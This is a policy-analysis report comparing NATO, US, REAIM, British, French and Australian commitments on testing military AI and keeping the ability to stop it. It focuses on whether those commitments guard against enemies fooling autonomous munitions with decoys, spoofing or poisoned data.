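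## Reliability and governability in NATO principles and political declarations

In NATO's principles and the main political declarations on military AI, governments promise to test systems before and during use, which officials call reliability, and to keep a way of stopping one that goes wrong, which they call governability. These promises protect less directly against enemy manipulation than physical limits do. A munition with a small fuel tank can't reach a distant town, even if an enemy takes over its software and nobody notices.

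A system is reliable if it performs safely, securely and robustly in the use its developers defined. It is governable if people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system. The munition that hunts launchers is reliable to the extent that it flies past tractors and dummies, and governable if an operator who sees it turn towards a tractor can call it off. Governability is therefore a fallback when reliability fails, and it matters most for the mistakes that testers didn't find.

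### From the Pentagon to NATO

Reliability and governability are two of the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. An advisory board had spent 15 months on the principles, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. Under the "reliable" principle, every AI capability must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test its "safety, security and effectiveness" within those uses for as long as it is in service. Under the "governable" principle, engineers must build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". The announcement is now in a historical section of the Pentagon's website, but Directive 3000.09 still refers to the principles.

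NATO's defence ministers endorsed six similar principles in October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. NATO replaced "effectiveness" with "robustness", which is an improvement because a munition that finds launchers in good weather is effective, but it is robust only if it still finds them when conditions change or an enemy interferes. NATO also added certification procedures to the reliability principle and "appropriate human-machine interaction" to the governability principle.

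The 2021 strategy is unusually direct in warning that some enemies will probably exploit weaknesses in allied AI. It commits NATO and its members to strive to protect their AI from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage, in line with the Reliability Principle". That wording is broad enough to include a decoy such as a heated dummy launcher. But the strategy treats manipulation as a reason to build and test systems better, and doesn't present human control as the remedy. A government that cites NATO's principles to show that spoofing makes human control necessary has to argue for that connection itself.

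Testing within "well-defined use cases" makes some misuse easy to identify. If testers have approved a munition only for use over open sea, an officer who sends it over farmland has clearly gone beyond that approval. The drawback is that, as with the design requirements in the Pentagon's directive, whoever writes the use case also decides whether the tests include decoys.

### The certification standard

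The 2021 strategy said allies should develop security certification requirements for AI, including threat analysis and audits for "stress-testing". A year later the ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. The board first met on 7 February 2023 and began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO (2023) expected to finish it by the end of that year and promised "concrete checks and balances", notably on governability, traceability and reliability. In late November a senior NATO official still expected to meet the deadline, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023).

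Three years later there is no public sign of a finished standard. NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), a web page updated on 30 November, describes the board as still existing. The page's timeline includes the start of work on the standard but not its completion. NATO may have issued the standard internally, although one of the standard's stated purposes was to build public trust, which would be a good reason to announce it.

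Even a finished standard might have done little about weapons that are easy to fool. In its description of the board, NATO calls the standard a "process standard", so it would cover how an organisation develops and manages AI, not necessarily how well the AI performs. NATO's own bodies would have to comply, but member states, which own nearly all of the alliance's weapons, could choose whether to use it. Project owners would also assess their own adherence to the principles. The board had instructions not to create unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly.

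The revised strategy of July 2024 is less ambitious about certification. In the published version, NATO plans an alliance-wide testing system but aims only for "a baseline recommendation of best practices" in testing and certification. In one section heading, NATO promises to minimise adversarial interference, but the paragraphs below it discuss international norms, disinformation and strategic foresight, not enemy deception of allied AI. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that NATO initially released only a summary with few details, so the full strategy may contain more. NATO also still presents the two strategies together, so the 2021 commitment on manipulation presumably stands.

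### Tests at NATO's ranges

NATO has made more progress with practical tests. Six members agreed in June 2025 to set up a network of "innovation ranges", where companies can try out new equipment. The range for uncrewed systems, in Latvia, ran its first testing campaign from 9 to 13 March 2026, according to NATO (2026).

UK Defence Journal's *Latvia drone range pushing NATO industry to meet reality* reports that over 90% of the electronic warfare systems in the first round of tests failed to stop heavily modified battlefield drones. Many companies had designed their equipment to defeat commercial drones, but the test drones used non-standard frequencies and hopped between them. Major Modris Kairišs, who runs the Latvian centre, said some companies then declined to join the second round because they feared for their reputations.

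The 90% is only a rough guide, since the article gives neither the number of systems nor the definition of failure. It still shows how much test results depend on the opponent testers choose. The same equipment might have done well against commercial drones, and a buyer would have learned very little about how it would perform in a war. The withdrawals also show a weakness in voluntary testing, because the companies with the worst products have the most reason to stay away.

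NATO has been developing a quality mark based on these tests. UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* explains that testers will score a counter-drone system from one to ten for each of several uses, such as protecting a convoy or a border. Observers from other ranges attend the tests to keep the methods consistent. There is no pass mark, and a senior NATO official said the badge is "not a certification". NATO expected to pilot the badge in September 2026.

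A score of this kind is far more informative than a promise of robustness, but its value for autonomous weapons depends on what the testers count. If they counted only the drones stopped, a gun that fired at everything in the sky would score highest. A buyer also needs to know how often the gun would fire at a friendly helicopter, particularly when the enemy is jamming the helicopter's identification signal.

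The badge applies to one configuration of a system, so a major update makes it less valid. A new type of enemy drone could do the same. NATO and its members were still discussing how often companies would have to repeat the tests.

The test results may soon affect many purchases. On 5 November 2026, NATO launched a marketplace where members can buy approved counter-drone systems without holding another tender (NATO, 2026). *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that it opened with 16 systems from five companies, and that there is a €3.1 million testing fund. Common testing saves each country from repeating the work, but if many armies skip their own trials because they trust NATO's, a trick that NATO's testers missed could work against all of them.

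### The Political Declaration

The United States took the same two ideas to a wider group of countries. The State Department published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reprints the revised text with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped develop the declaration. Endorsements rose from 32 at the start of November 2023 to 54 by the following March, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and to 58 by November 2024.

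On reliability, endorsing states say they should subject the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance". The wording omits NATO's term "robustness". None of the declaration's ten measures mentions an enemy, though "security" could cover manipulation. Steene and Jenks explain that testing should be more rigorous when failure would have more serious consequences. This approach is sensible and resembles aviation's, but aviation also specifies numbers.

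The declaration's clause on governability became looser between February and November. Under the February version, states were to design military AI so that people could disengage or deactivate it, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. In the November version, deactivation is one example of how to respond to unintended behaviour, and the ability to respond is one example of an "appropriate safeguard". A state could now argue that a munition with a timer and no off switch complies, as it could under the UN talks' December 2025 draft.

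Governability doesn't always require a person. Steene and Jenks give the example of a space rocket that monitors itself and self-destructs if something goes wrong. The process is automatic because a machine can react faster than someone at a console. A similar device could help against some kinds of deception. For example, a munition could compare its satellite position with an estimate from its own motion sensors and abort if the two differed by more than 500 metres. This might catch a spoofed signal that no operator would notice, unless the enemy shifted the position slowly enough to look like ordinary sensor drift.

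The declaration applies to all military AI, including payroll systems and the decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But it requires only that a state's own defence personnel be able to audit its systems, and Steene and Jenks state explicitly that this doesn't extend to outsiders.

The current US administration appears never to have formally withdrawn from the declaration, but because the declaration isn't binding, the administration can ignore it without withdrawing. It has lost interest in leading such efforts. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes a rapid shift from multilateral leadership under President Biden to a more isolationist approach under President Trump. The June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 also revoked some of Biden's restrictions on national-security AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's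 national security AI memo gets right and leaves unresolved*.

### The three REAIM summits

Each summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced a non-binding text. The figures for the first two summits come from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, and those for the third come from *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

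| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | Declined | Declined |

The Hague text mostly recorded concerns, including the possible unreliability of AI and the extent of human involvement. The Seoul text went further on both, calling for safeguards against malfunctions and for appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgment and control over the use of force. Its security language was largely about keeping dangerous AI away from irresponsible actors, which would not stop an opposing army from fooling an AI system with heated plywood decoys.

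The A Coruña text affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and calls for clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training, according to the Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. It also encourages states to share information about national oversight where security allows. A ministry could reasonably read "robust testing" as including tests against decoys and false signals, but it could also test thoroughly for ordinary faults alone and consider the commitment met.

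Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña signed the joint declaration on the day. Several delegates blamed tensions between the United States and Europe, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The Spanish ministry's later list of 45 includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, but not Poland, Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania. Latvia is missing even though its range has run some of the alliance's most demanding public tests, so signing is evidently a poor guide to how seriously a country takes robustness.

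The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", as Dawn reported. They want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. The comparison fits limits on where and when an army may use its weapons well, but it fits testing less well. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does. But an army that discovers its munition dives at decoys can fix the problem or stop wasting munitions, even if its enemy tests nothing. Testing takes time and money, but governments should find it easier to agree on than limits on use.

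According to RSIS, it is unclear whether there will be a fourth summit. UN member states have begun a parallel process on military AI, with a first informal meeting planned for Geneva in June 2026, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

### An off switch and a convincing dummy

An off switch can prevent a wrong strike only if somebody notices the mistake, has time to act on it and sends a command that works. If these three conditions are independent, the chance of stopping the strike is the product of their probabilities.

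Suppose a munition starts a wrong attack on 8% of its flights. The operator has enough time to react in 80% of those cases, and the abort command works 99% of the time. If a fault causes the wrong attack and makes the munition swerve visibly, the operator might notice it 90% of the time. The chance of stopping the attack is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.99, or about 71%, which cuts the rate of wrong strikes from 8% to about 2.3%.

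If a convincing dummy launcher causes the error, the operator might notice only 10% of the time. The chance of stopping the attack then falls to about 8%, and wrong strikes still happen on 7.4% of flights. An abort command that always worked would barely lower that rate. Doubling the chance that the operator notices, perhaps with a scout's report, would lower it only to about 6.7%. The munition's reliability against dummies therefore matters far more than the operator's ability to abort.

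The wording of the governability principles makes this problem worse. The Pentagon, NATO and the Political Declaration all tie deactivation to "unintended behaviour". But a munition that dives at a farmhouse because it has been made to look like a launcher, with the same shape and heat, is behaving as its designers intended. Only the consequence is unintended, and operators may not see it until the farmhouse has been hit. The same principles do refer to detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, so a strict reviewer could ask how operators would recognise a successful deception, but the texts don't require reviewers to do so.

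An off switch is more useful after the first mistake. Suppose an army launches ten of these munitions a day in one sector. If nobody inspects the farmyard for three days, the army will have launched about 30 more. If a reconnaissance drone photographs the wreckage within an hour, commanders can withdraw the munition after at most one or two more launches. This kind of governability depends less on the weapon than on how quickly the army checks its strikes, which the principles barely address.

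An enemy can also exploit operators who correctly follow the governability principle. If a few false radar tracks make a working air-defence system look faulty, its crew may switch it off just before a real attack. Training that rewards operators only for stopping a misbehaving system would make this trick easier, so crews also need practice at recognising a system that is working properly under attack.

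### How testable these commitments are

| Question | NATO's 2021 principles and strategy | NATO's planned badge | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the threat? | Interference, manipulation and sabotage, in general terms | Drone attacks in particular settings | Only failures and unintended behaviour |
| Measure and threshold? | None | A score from one to ten, but no pass mark | None |
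| Names who tests? | NATO or national procedures | NATO's innovation ranges | Each state decides |
| Failure blocks fielding? | No | No, though buyers may choose another system | No |
| Outsiders see the evidence? | No duty to publish | Buyers see the score | States release "appropriate information" |

A state that never tested its munition would clearly fall short of both the principles and the declaration. If it tested the munition and found that it dived at dummies on 60% of passes, the state could still field it and claim to have complied, unless national rules set a limit. The badge comes closer to a testable requirement because it produces a result that buyers can compare with others. However, NATO has planned it for counter-drone equipment, not for weapons that search for targets on the ground.

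### The case for soft commitments

CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) concedes that the Political Declaration is neither a treaty nor a detailed framework, but defends it as a blueprint for a growing consensus. Governments can agree on such a text quickly because it doesn't bind them. The declaration gained 58 endorsers in less than two years, while the CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

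Soft principles can also lead to firmer requirements. The Pentagon's 2020 principles had no thresholds, but the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 assigned named officials to write testable requirements for applying them. A shared vocabulary makes it easier for allies to compare their tests, which matters if one country's munitions rely on another's reconnaissance drones.

The record so far gives this defence only modest support. NATO set a deadline for turning its principles into a certification standard, but almost three years after that deadline it apparently still hasn't done so. The consensus was also fragile, since the United States, which had launched the Political Declaration, declined to sign the A Coruña text in 2026. NATO's most useful evidence on robustness came from a range where testers flew difficult drones at the equipment and recorded the results.

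Governments that still support the Political Declaration could make it more useful without renegotiating it. They have already promised to release appropriate information about how they carry it out. Each year, they could publish how many AI-enabled weapons they fielded, how many of those an independent red team had tested, and how many they changed or rejected as a result. An enemy could not learn from these figures which decoys work best.

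## British, French and Australian guidance on proving AI dependable

NATO's principles and the Political Declaration leave each state to decide how to show that its military AI is reliable. Britain and Australia have published rules on this for their defence staff, while France has mainly tried to distinguish the autonomous weapons it accepts from those it rejects. The British rules are the most detailed, and they come fairly close to setting a requirement that a weapon could fail to meet if it were easily fooled.

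### What an assurance case contains

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes assurance as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument, so that decision makers know how much confidence to place in a system. The result, often called an assurance case, begins with a claim that a system is fit for a stated use, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written with the Pentagon in mind, builds on explicit claims of this kind. The evidence ranges from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity test reports, and assurance continues for as long as the system is in use.

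A short case for the recognition software in the munition that hunts launchers might look like this. The main claim is that the software can pick out launchers well enough for an attack over farmland, by day, between April and October. Four smaller claims support it:

1. **It recognises real launchers.** The evidence is a set of trials in the weather that forecasters expect for those months.
2. **It ignores civilian vehicles.** In 3,000 independent passes over tractors and lorries it made no false match, which puts the error rate below about 0.1%.
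3. **An enemy can't easily make it choose the wrong target.** This needs evidence on at least four methods:
   - dummies, from red-team trials in which no dummy draws an attack on more than 5% of passes
   - painted patterns, from flights at the distances where the munition commits to a target
   - poisoned training data, from records of where each picture came from and a search for hidden triggers
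   - hacked software, from access controls and a check of the target profile before launch
4. **If it chooses wrongly, the harm stays small.** The evidence comes from tests of the timer, the area limits and the supervisor.

This layout makes some omissions easy to see. If the developers have only a security certificate for the third claim, the parts about dummies and painted patterns have no support.

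An assurance case can also look stronger than it is. If reviewers are 95% confident about each of the four enemy methods, and the four are independent, they should be only about 81% confident about all four together. That figure also assumes the enemy has no fifth method, which no trial can prove. A good case would therefore state that the list may be incomplete and rely on the fourth claim to limit the damage from unlisted methods.

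### What British policy requires

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The ministry argues that requiring live supervision could be an unnecessary constraint, for example when defending a ship against hypersonic missiles.

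The British reasons for human involvement are mainly legal and ethical. The 2022 policy lists unpredictability, bias and unclear responsibility among the main challenges of military AI, but not enemy deception. It deals with enemies only under the principle that AI must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", and the ministry explains "secure" in terms of cybersecurity, data protection and privacy. That explanation does not specifically cover decoys such as a heated dummy launcher.

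The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive usually known as JSP 936, does much better. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Among other things, the people responsible for an AI system must:

- define performance targets and show that the AI meets them, with a level of confidence that reflects the risk of failure
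- analyse how an enemy could interfere with the AI's performance, including by poisoning its data
- demonstrate that the AI behaves safely when it meets inputs outside the conditions it was designed for
- constrain its behaviour, for example by place, time or function
- test both old and new behaviour after an update
- tell the person who owns the risk about all remaining known vulnerabilities

The duty to analyse interference also covers a "misleading input" that makes the AI give a wrong answer. Such an input could be a dummy launcher or a painted pattern, and it doesn't require breaking into the system. Although this wording is in the directive's security section, a team that tested only the encryption on the munition's data link would struggle to show that it had complied.

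Some useful steps are only recommendations. Designers should minimise the ways an enemy can attack the AI, as far as is reasonably practicable, and teams should provide evidence that their tests were sufficient. Where AI advises an operator, teams should also identify other sources of information. These could give a supervisor the independent view often needed to recognise a dummy.

The British directive's requirements depend on whether a team includes dummies in the AI's "operational design domain", the conditions it is meant to work in. If it does, the munition has to meet its performance targets in that domain; if not, the team must still show that the munition behaves safely when it encounters dummies. A munition that dives at dummies on 60% of passes would struggle to meet either requirement, at least over farmland. In this respect the directive is stricter than the Pentagon's, which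 lets officials decide what result is required.

JSP 936 has two large gaps. The first is that the project's own side sets the performance targets, and the directive doesn't explicitly require one for deception. The second is "tailoring", which makes a "must" in the directive somewhat weaker than it looks. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that some AI can't meet every requirement, and the team must then assess and manage the additional risk. According to the cover note, the directive is in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

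The directive also offers a way to choose a threshold. When AI replaces an older system or a human decision, the team must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable, and may then aim to be "globally at least equivalent" to them. If aircrews attack a certain dummy on 20% of passes, a munition that attacks it on 60% isn't equivalent. This standard is sensible because it compares the new weapon with what it would replace, but it only works if somebody has tested the aircrews against dummies too.

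### Who signs in Britain

Who approves a project depends on its ethical risk rating, which combines the severity and likelihood of harm. Critical and severe risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Moderate and minor risks stay within the organisation that runs the project, such as the Army. Under the directive, weapons merit "special attention" but do not automatically need a minister's approval.

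The approver is chosen by the residual rating, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a team rates the danger of being deceived by dummies as major, then lowers it to moderate because it assumes a supervisor will reject three out of four false matches. The decision now stays within the Army. If the assumption is wrong, the more senior officials who might have caught the mistake don't review the project. Choosing the approver by the rating without safeguards would avoid this, but it would send more projects to busy people.

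The directive does set some firm limits. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the people in charge must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. If it is too hard to establish whether AI is dependable, they must not adopt it. Neither rule sets a numerical threshold, so both depend on officials being willing to apply them.

Each part of the ministry must also send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check. A named senior officer in each part oversees this work. The UK Ministry of Defence states in its 2025 report that these officers make sure procedures exist but do not develop, test or certify AI systems. Other people therefore have to find out whether the munition attacks dummies.

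### British practice since 2024

By October 2025, 17 organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had nominated such an officer. The UK Ministry of Defence described its implementation as "at a formative stage" and named the shortage of qualified staff as the most significant challenge across all the officers' statements. Its report is good evidence that the ministry has set up the offices, but it doesn't discuss adversarial attacks or give the number of systems tested, changed or rejected, so it provides almost no evidence about how hard British AI is to fool.

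The second part of JSP 936 contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, which presumably helps teams decide whether a weakness is major or moderate. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for an AI ethics tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, lists that part as unavailable to the general public. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for people who build and supply military AI. The law firm Burges Salmon considers the handbook an important indication of how the ministry expects developers and suppliers to produce evidence in practice.

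JSP 936 may not yet put much pressure on suppliers. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that the directive requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but finds that this requirement has not yet led to concrete contract terms. A system that tested well can fail six months later because the enemy has adapted, for example by using a new decoy. If the contract doesn't oblige the supplier to retrain the software, the army may discover the decoy and still have to negotiate a fix.

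The UK Ministry of Defence has prioritised speed in 2026. In a June letter to all staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), its leaders wrote that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries. They promised work on the legal and ethical framework for AI, and said they would explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". Fast evaluation would help with planning software, but in a munition the model is only one component, and testers still have to fly the seeker past dummies.

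JSP 936 is due for review at least every two years, so a review should have taken place by November 2026, but no revised edition seems to be public. In October, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) called for mandatory testing and more transparency about implementation. The directive already makes some testing mandatory on paper, so Cole and Wilkinson are probably asking for tests that teams can't drop by tailoring the requirements, and for results that somebody outside the ministry can see.

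They also describe an agreement from August 2026 that gives Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. This could help a great deal against deception, because real footage probably includes many of the dummies a British weapon would meet. But it also means the enemy arranged some of the scenes in the training data. JSP 936 requires teams to assure and record where their data come from, but a picture with a fully recorded origin can still be mislabelled. If enough dummies are labelled as launchers, the software will learn to attack dummies.

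### The French dividing line

France relies less on proof of performance. Its 2019 defence AI report called for respect for international law, sufficient human control and the continuing responsibility of commanders. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons from those with some autonomous functions. It advised France to renounce the first kind, which could change their own rules of operation and engage targets outside any framework that commanders had set. It accepted the second kind under conditions, because commanders still assess the situation and assign the weapon its task.

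The French position against fully autonomous weapons is mainly about command. Such a weapon would, by its design, break the link between a commander's decision and the use of force, even if no enemy could deceive it. This loss of control supports that position directly, while hacking and decoys would at most add to the case.

An enemy can make an accepted weapon behave much like a rejected one. Suppose a French commander orders a munition to attack launchers within a certain valley, and an intruder changes the target profile and erases the boundary. The munition then attacks targets and areas that no commander approved. It is still in the accepted category, because its designers never gave it the power to rewrite its orders.

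The French distinction helps even less against decoys, because a munition that attacks a decoy is still following its orders. The commander assessed the valley, assigned the task and kept responsibility, but the munition still dived at a dummy in a farmyard. To prevent that, France needs testing rules in addition to the distinction.

### Australia's accountable officers

Australia began with voluntary tools. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 report from its defence scientists, offered project teams a checklist, a risk matrix and, for demanding projects, a more formal assurance plan. In papers for the UN talks, Australia had also described a "system of control", in which human control builds up through many steps, from design and legal review to training and mission orders. On this view, no one needs to watch each strike if the earlier steps are good enough. The approach has a weakness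 against an enemy who learns, because most of the steps take place before the enemy has seen the weapon.

The newer rules are compulsory but very short. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires AI to perform reliably in well-defined uses, "with resilience to change or interference". "Interference" easily covers jamming and spoofing and probably covers decoys. But the policy gives no examples and no measure of resilience, so testers could jam a munition's data link without ever testing the munition against decoys.

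The policy's main safeguard is a named official, the "Accountable Officer", who answers for an AI system at each stage of its life. This officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the next officer before handing over the system. If the purchasing team knows that a munition dives at dummies on 60% of passes, the army unit that receives it should know too. Otherwise, a weakness that testers found years earlier could easily be forgotten when staff change.

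Officers must also monitor and address the risks of unintended bias and unintentional harm, and report on how they do so. But the policy doesn't specify when a risk is too high to accept. The Australians surely expect officers to refuse some systems, and weapons must also pass a legal review.

The Accountable Officer also chooses the "control model", which describes how people and machines share the work. The Australian Department of Defence's examples range from a human in the loop to machines teaming with other machines. The department ties human judgment to lawfulness and accountability, as Britain does, and doesn't present it as a remedy for interference. An officer could reasonably decide that a munition with poor resilience needs closer supervision, but the policy doesn't tell officers to link supervision to resilience.

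### How testable the three are

| Question | British JSP 936 | French dividing line of 2021 | Australian policy of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the threat? | Poisoned data and misleading inputs | No, it depends on command | "Interference", without examples |
| Measure and threshold? | Teams must set performance targets, but not explicitly for deception | None | None |
| Names who tests? | Project teams, with separate data for verification | No | No, though testing is one of the required controls |
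| Failure blocks fielding? | Sometimes, but officials can often accept the risk | Only for fully autonomous weapons, however robust | Only if an officer or a legal review stops it |
| Outsiders see the evidence? | Internal auditors could; the public sees summaries | Not part of the distinction | Parliament and the national auditor could ask |

The British guidance is the strongest on threats and measures. Australia's policy is slightly better on outside scrutiny because it lists the parliamentary committees and the audit office that oversee the department. But these bodies already existed, and the policy doesn't require anyone to send them test results, so a committee would have to know enough to ask about decoys.

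### Whether paperwork can make a weapon robust

Most of the British and Australian duties require people to document, assess or sign something. It is reasonable to count such duties as robustness requirements because a breach is clear. If a British team has never considered misleading inputs, an auditor can establish that from the files without knowing what error rate would be acceptable. These duties also cover new enemy deceptions, since a duty to analyse misleading inputs applies to next year's decoy without any change to the text.

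Requiring a signature can also change a decision. An official might ignore a 60% failure rate in an annex but hesitate to sign a page that states it, knowing that an inquiry could cite the page. And procedures can work well, as they do for airliner software.

A signed approval does not make the munition any harder to fool. Reviewers may also disagree about whether the evidence is good enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on discussions about using assurance cases to certify autonomous machinery. One problem raised was how to find objective criteria so that, ideally, different auditors would reach the same result. Auditors also need a high level of expertise in both safety and data science, which the British ministry finds hard to recruit.

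Britain has seen an assurance case fail badly. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and treated the work as a paperwork exercise, so they missed the danger. The Nimrod fire was an accident, but an enemy actively looks for faults that a weapon's assurance case has missed.

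The objections seem stronger for duties that stand alone, because an auditor can use such duties to show that a team failed to do its job, but not that the munition is too easy to fool. The duties become a robustness requirement when someone has to write down a limit before the trials and faces a consequence for missing it. JSP 936 comes close to this. The ministry could add rules that performance targets for weapons must cover deception, that someone outside the project must set them, and that only the second permanent secretary may approve an exception.

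The ministry could also test the reviewers by taking 20 assurance cases for weapons, secretly removing the trials against dummies from ten of them, and counting how many of those ten the reviewers reject. If they reject nine, their approval is some evidence that a weapon has been through such trials, but if they reject only four, an approved weapon may well be one that nobody has tried to fool.
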